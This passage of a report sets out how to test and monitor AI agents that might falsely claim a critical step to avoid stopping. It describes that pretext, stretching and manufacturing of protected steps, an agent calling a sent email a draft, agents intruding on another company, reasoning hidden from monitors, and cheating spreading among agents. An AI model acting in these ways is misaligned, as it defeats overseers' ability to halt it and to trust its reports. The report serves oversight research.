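Based on the earlier cost figures, the company would be better off not giving such an agent the exception. A true claim saves a $20,000 repair but costs about $2,250, because the agent needs another 45 seconds on average and overloading a server costs $50 a second. A false claim that lasts the full 120 seconds costs $6,000. Averaged over all stop requests, true claims save about $577 per request and false ones cost about $868. The company would break even at a false-claim rate of about 10%.

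That break-even rate applies only to this example, and a shorter limit or an easier repair would change it. If a harness can measure the switchover directly, the question is unnecessary for that step.

Even if the agent makes no false claims at 200 ordinary stops, its actual false-claim rate could still be about 1.5%, as with the 200 rehearsals. Stops in the same recording also tend to have similar results, so 200 stops spread over 100 migrations are more informative than 200 spread over five. Biyani and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole tasks when they estimated their margins of error.

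A tester can count false claims from recordings, but stretching and chaining develop over time, so testing for them requires live runs on a copy of the data. In those runs, the tester can measure how long the agent keeps its protection after the labelled step ends, and whether it begins another critical step after the stop request. To detect manufacturing, the tester can compare agents that know about the exception with agents that don't, measuring the share of time each group spends in critical steps before any stop request arrives. If the first group spends 20% of its time in critical steps and the second spends 4%, the exception is probably influencing the first group's plans.

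Two additions help to separate honest mistakes from pretexts. In a fresh session with no stop pending, the tester can show the model the same point in the task and ask whether interrupting it would do damage. A model that says "no" but claims protection when told to stop probably isn't mistaken. The tester can also borrow the reversal from the loophole study. In one version, declaring the step critical gives the agent more time. In the other, it makes the harness stop the agent sooner, because a recovery script is ready. An agent that is honestly wrong should give the same answer in both.

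Scoring should use recorded actions wherever possible, because keyword searches are easy to get wrong. Munirathinam's first scoring program searched the agents' final messages for the word "recuse", which was also part of the test account's name, "recuse-demo". As a result, the program credited an agent with noticing a stop request that nobody had sent. Runs without any stop request exposed the mistake, so every test should include such runs.

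### Whether the agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Based on the text before the stop request, the estimates averaged 0.92 for SWE-bench and 0.97 for Terminal-Bench, but only 0.43 for SWE-chat, whose sessions come from real developers. Including the stop request and the reply raised the SWE-chat average to 0.79.

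The same two judges gave an average of 0.81 to a separate set of transcripts from real use, so the SWE-chat sessions with a stop request looked no more like tests than ordinary work did. They also looked less like tests when the request came near the end of the session (an average of 0.74) than when it came near the start (0.85). Longer histories may be more convincing, although other features of the transcripts also varied.

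These scores are outside models' judgments, and the agent under test may notice different clues or none. The tester can get more direct evidence by changing how closely the agent believes it is being watched. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, a note that a human auditor would review every file change reduced Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 runs to 26. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%, and the rates of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini hardly changed. These differences are only suggestive, because the note's effect did not pass the study's planned statistical test, which covered five models and left out Kimi. If the same kind of note reduces an agent's false claims, the company should expect more false claims when the agent thinks nobody is watching.

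Recordings of the company's own migrations make the most convincing test material, and the company can keep adding new ones that no model has seen in training. The text of the exception should appear in the agent's instructions on every job, because an agent that sees it only in tests could learn to treat it as a sign that it is being tested. The company can also occasionally stop real migrations during the copying, when an interruption does little harm. These drills can't cover the switchover, but any claim to be in a critical step during the 40 minutes of copying is false.

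## Detecting false criticality claims in operation

Good test results don't guarantee honest claims later, because the agent may have recognised the test and the company will keep changing the model, the instructions and the data. Once the agent handles live orders, the company has to look for false claims in the records of ordinary work. These checks matter wherever the agent's claims still affect how long a stop takes, as in a 90-second switchover that nobody has redesigned.

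### What to record

The harness should ask the agent once a minute whether it is safe to stop, and record the answer ("safe" or "critical") with a timestamp. The agent answers before any stop request arrives, so a false "critical" gains it no running time at that moment. Nobody can collect these answers afterwards, so the harness has to ask throughout every job.

The harness also records when each protected step begins and ends, every command the agent sends during it, and every tool reply. After a stop request, it should record whatever the agent does next, even if the agent makes no claim, because most of the non-compliance that Biyani and colleagues found on SWE-bench was silent.

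The agent must not be able to edit these records. Lee and colleagues kept the audit logs of their office benchmark on a server separate from the agent's work computer. One agent, gpt-oss-120b, sent a public status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required sign-off, then described it as a draft in its final report. A reviewer with only the report would have believed that the update hadn't been sent. For the migration, the harness can likewise write to a log server that the agent can't reach.

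### Comparing claims before and after a stop

A stop request doesn't change the state of the databases, so if requests arrive at random moments, an honest agent should call its work critical about as often just after a request as in its routine answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents answered "critical" in 20 of 400 routine reports (5%) but claimed a critical step at 36 of 120 randomly timed stops (30%). Over both groups, 56 of 520 answers were "critical", or 10.8%. The usual test divides the difference between the groups by the variation that chance would produce at that shared rate:

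z = (0.30 − 0.05) / √(0.108 × 0.892 × (1/400 + 1/120)) ≈ 7.7

Chance alone rarely produces a z above 2, so something about the stop request is changing the agents' answers.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 430 observations in each group. It has plenty of routine reports, but at twenty stop requests a year, it would need more than 21 years to collect 430 stops. Real requests also tend to arrive during slow switchovers, so their timing isn't random.

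The company therefore needs drills, in which the harness sends a stop request at a random moment. The drill only needs the agent's answer, so the harness can let the step finish if the request arrives during the switchover. A company with many agents can pool the results from those that run the same model with the same instructions. It should take only one routine report from each job, because reports from the same job tend to agree.

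A single stop can reveal a contradiction for the engineer to investigate. If the agent answered "safe" at 10:14:00, sent no command that changes data, and then claimed a critical step at 10:14:20, one of the two answers was wrong. The agent may have been honestly correcting itself.

This comparison detects claims that appear only when they delay a stop, as we would expect of a pretext. It misses an agent that exaggerates all the time, because its answers are the same before and after a stop request. Comparing routine reports with the rehearsals would still reveal an agent that answers "critical" in 30% of those reports, since the switchover takes up under 4% of the job in rehearsal. The before-and-after comparison also misses plans chosen to be hard to interrupt, because an agent following one can truthfully answer "critical" both times.

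### Durations just under the limit

An agent that stretches a critical step has a reason to end it shortly before its protection runs out. In the 200 rehearsals, two switchovers (1%) took longer than 110 seconds. Among 60 live switchovers, the engineer would expect at most one or two to end in the last ten seconds before the 120-second limit. If nine do, chance is a poor explanation, even if the true rate is three times the rate in rehearsals.

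A slow server could also be responsible, but it would push some switchovers past 120 seconds. Nine switchovers end between 110 and 120 seconds and none run over, which suggests that the agent is responding to the limit. The engineer can check this by setting the limit at 110 seconds for half of the jobs. If the switchover times in those jobs now cluster just below 110 seconds, the server isn't the cause.

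An agent can escape this check by stretching the step less. A 90-second switchover prolonged to 105 seconds looks like an ordinary slow run, since 24 of the rehearsals took more than 100 seconds. The extra 15 seconds would cost $750 at $50 a second, so this gap isn't very expensive. Chaining is a more serious gap, because every step in a chain can have a normal length. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this check on AI agents, so its error rate in practice is unknown.

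### Replaying steps and cutting them

The most direct way to check a claim is to interrupt the same step again on an isolated copy of the system, as in the rehearsals. The company needs a snapshot from the start of the protected step to do this. The harness replays the logged commands and halts at the point where the engineer pressed stop, and a program then checks the copy for damage.

Repeating the replay with cuts every ten seconds also reveals whether an agent claimed protection for longer than it needed. If an agent claimed protection for half an hour, but only the cuts within one 90-second period split any orders, the rest of the half hour needed no protection. An agent can't avoid detection by exaggerating consistently, because the replay doesn't depend on its answers.

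Replays take time, so the company will probably check only a sample of claims. The sample should be random, and the harness should draw it after the job so that the agent can't predict which claims the company will check. If 10% of claims are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false claim. If only 1% are false, the chance is 26%, and the company would need about 300 replays to raise it to 95%.

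Replaying the interruption in a copy of the system doesn't catch an agent that deliberately created the danger it reports, because that danger is real. The copy also leaves out other companies' systems, so a harmless replay doesn't refute an agent's claim that a payment provider would block a shop's account after a dropped connection. Even when a replay does refute a claim, the engineer can't tell from it whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

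### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. An agent might write that the copying is safe to stop but that calling it critical would let it finish. It might also write, half an hour before any stop request, that moving an early batch would make the job hard to interrupt. This second statement would be direct evidence of manufacturing, which the other checks mostly miss.

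*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI already reviews its internal coding agents in a similar way. After a session ends, a model examines the agent's tool use and reasoning, and people look at the suspicious cases. This review can't shorten a delay that has already happened, but it can help decide whether to accept the agent's next claim.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that bear on how far a reviewer can trust an agent's written reasoning. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, the text must be readable, and it must reflect what the model computed. A monitor that reads the reasoning must catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better than one that sees only the actions.

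Some of these conditions hold less well for recent models. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, and that it could complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos-class models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it considered the model's reasoning legible and found no spontaneous obfuscation.

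In the system card it published with Astra, OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI measured this in ordinary conditions and when it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions.

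OpenAI also suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would weaken this check, because an agent needs very little reasoning to label a step "critical". Planning to create a critical step takes more thought, so it seems more likely to leave evidence, though nobody has tested either case.

Telling a model about the monitor can reduce the evidence available in its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, doing so could make Astra shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A company that rents its model may not see the full reasoning at all, since the developer may withhold it for reasons such as keeping competitors from training on it.

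An agent's written admission that a claim is false is therefore strong evidence against it, but reasoning with no sign of deception is only weak evidence that the claim is true. A company can measure whether reading the reasoning is worth the effort by having reviewers judge 100 claims whose truth it already knows from replays, some with the logs alone and others with the reasoning as well. If the reasoning doesn't improve their judgments, the company can spend the money on more replays.

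These methods work only if the monitor is running. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

It would be easier to have agents report their own false claims, but they seem unlikely to do so. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour, such as using a leaked answer. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that another model judged to warrant a report. They never reported the most severe cases, even when Golchin and Wetter rewarded them for using the tool. The reward mainly produced reports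 about trivial matters, which raised the total to 147% of the number warranted.

The models could also choose whether a report went to an AI monitor or to a junior, senior or lead human reviewer. They mostly picked the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead. An agent that makes a criticality claim should therefore have no say in who checks the claim.

### Why most flagged claims may be honest

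Suppose 1% of criticality claims are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are false, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 true claims. Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, about 15%, are false.

| Share of claims that are false | False claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are false |
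|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 82% | 90% | 5% | 99% |

Flagging fewer honest claims makes a flag much more reliable, while catching nearly every false claim hardly helps, because every mistaken flag is on an honest claim. The last row uses the agent from the earlier test example, 82% of whose claims would be false in operation. A flag on one of that agent's claims is almost certainly right, so the company must estimate how often an agent makes false claims before it can interpret a flag.

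A second check can sort the flagged claims. Suppose the company replays all 585, and the replay has the same error rates as the first check but makes its mistakes independently. It would flag 81 of the false claims again and about 25 of the honest ones, so about 77% of the claims that fail both checks would be false. This figure depends on independence, which is more likely when the checks use quite different evidence, such as a replay and a reading of the agent's reasoning, than when two models read the same log.

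### Exceptions that became routine in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with self-declared exceptions. Many record systems have a "break the glass" feature that lets a doctor or nurse open a file they normally can't see by declaring a need. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the usual safeguards are a stated reason, an automatic log and a later review.

In one month in 2006, hospital staff in central Norway used exceptional access to patient records more than 295,000 times. They opened about 54% of some 99,000 patients' records this way, and about 43% of the roughly 12,000 users did so. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, concluded that such uses were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Reviewing each of that month's uses for one minute would have taken about 4,900 hours, or a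 month's work for some 30 people.

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, examines access to genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto that had introduced a warning screen. Portuguese law restricts these reports to a small group of specialists. Between May 2009 and December 2012, staff outside that group abandoned 45% of their attempts after seeing the warning, but went ahead 3,071 times. The authorised group opened reports only 567 times, so outsiders made 84% of the successful accesses, the same share as before the hospital introduced the screen.

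The reasons staff gave were of little use to a reviewer. One frequent user chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" all 131 times. Another typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's exam. These reasons may well have been true, and Ferreira and colleagues suspected that the list of authorised staff was out of date. If agents invoke a stop exception in most jobs, the engineer should likewise check whether the approved list is missing a step or the step needs a redesign.

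Similar habits developed around the cabinets nurses take medicines from. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent use of the emergency override and links it to queues and confusion about when overrides are allowed. One proposal is to allow overrides only for specific medical reasons, much as a list of approved steps limits what an agent can claim is critical.

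Frequent use doesn't prove abuse, though. At the University of Chicago, doctors could mark a CT scan order as STAT, meaning an emergency. Cui, Chung and colleagues (2020) found in *Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering* that doctors had marked 51% of 3,345 orders this way. In a preliminary review of 227 STAT orders, only 6% seemed inappropriate. But the reviewers relied on the doctor's explanation in the order, so the review had the same weakness as judging an agent by its own account. Cui and colleagues expected the full review to find many more inappropriate orders.

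Doctors and agents differ too much for these percentages to predict how often agents will make false claims. Companies will probably have the same difficulty reviewing claims that the hospitals had, because an agent can produce claims even faster than a hospital's staff. A company should therefore limit claims to the number it can check.

### Responding to a suspected or confirmed false claim

If a flag arrives while the step is still running, the engineer has to decide whether to cut the step off. In the earlier example of the overloaded server with 60 seconds left, letting the step finish costs $3,000, while cutting it off costs $20,000 if the claim is true and roughly nothing if it is false. With a 15% chance that the claim is false, cutting it off costs $17,000 on average, so the engineer should let the step finish and investigate afterwards. Cutting it off becomes cheaper only when the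 chance of a false claim exceeds 85%. For the suspected data leak, cutting the step off was already cheaper, so the flag doesn't change the decision.

A single flag isn't enough to withdraw the exception, because most flagged claims may be honest. Once a replay confirms that a claim was false, the company should withdraw the exception from every agent that runs the same model with the same instructions, since they would probably make the same claim in the same situation. The harness can still protect steps it measures itself, and an outside judge can consider the rest before they begin. Withdrawing the exception is therefore reasonable even if the agent made an honest mistake.

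The company should then replay earlier claims by the same model, starting with those that delayed a stop the longest. It should also check which of its numbers it based on those claims. For example, if the engineer used stretched switchovers to set the 120-second limit, that limit is too long.

If better information doesn't stop the false claims, the developer may have to retrain the model. A retrained model needs new tests before it gets the exception back. A company that rents the model can instead change the model's instructions, switch to another model and report the case to the developer.

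### Whether penalties teach concealment

Penalising false claims in training can teach a model to hide them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Vaid (2026), describes two experiments. In the first, Baker and colleagues found that a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. In the second, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues penalised only the final actions. Concealment still arose and carried over to tasks the models had not seen.

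*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its models could pass a programming task dishonestly only by tampering with a file, which a simple file comparison always detected. An honest success earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a success by tampering earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. As the penalty increased, one model's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems not used in training, and from 14% to 3% on another.

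The detector may explain much of the difference, though the experiments also differed in other ways. A model that has left an altered file behind can't hide it by rewording its reasoning. If developers penalise false criticality claims, they should therefore test for them with replays or the harness's own measurements, and keep the agent's reasoning out of the reward. They should also make the penalty large enough that a run with a false claim always earns less than a run in which the agent stopped when told to. In *Countdown-Code*, a detected cheat still earned at least 0.25, more than an honest failure.

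Since penalties on actions alone can also lead to concealment, the company should keep at least one check out of training. If the check used in training stops detecting false claims but the other still detects them, the model has probably learned to satisfy the first check.

### False claims that other agents can see

A false claim can also affect agents that didn't make it. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Many of the agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

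Some agents still copied cheats that had been caught. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially when repeated. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

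Applying this to stop exceptions is an inference, since no agent in these experiments received a stop request. An agent that sees the harness accept another agent's dubious claim might take that as permission. Lee and colleagues found some support for this, since the agent cited the tool allowing the action as a reason in 23% of the violations they examined. There are also reasons to doubt the inference. Every honest solution in Vaid's experiments failed the faulty test, whereas an agent that receives a stop request can always comply by stopping. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

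The company can easily keep criticality claims, and the harness's decisions on them, out of any record that other agents read. If a false claim has already appeared in a shared record, marking it as rejected is probably not enough. The company should remove it, add an explicit warning for agents that may have seen it, and include those agents' later claims in the next round of replays.
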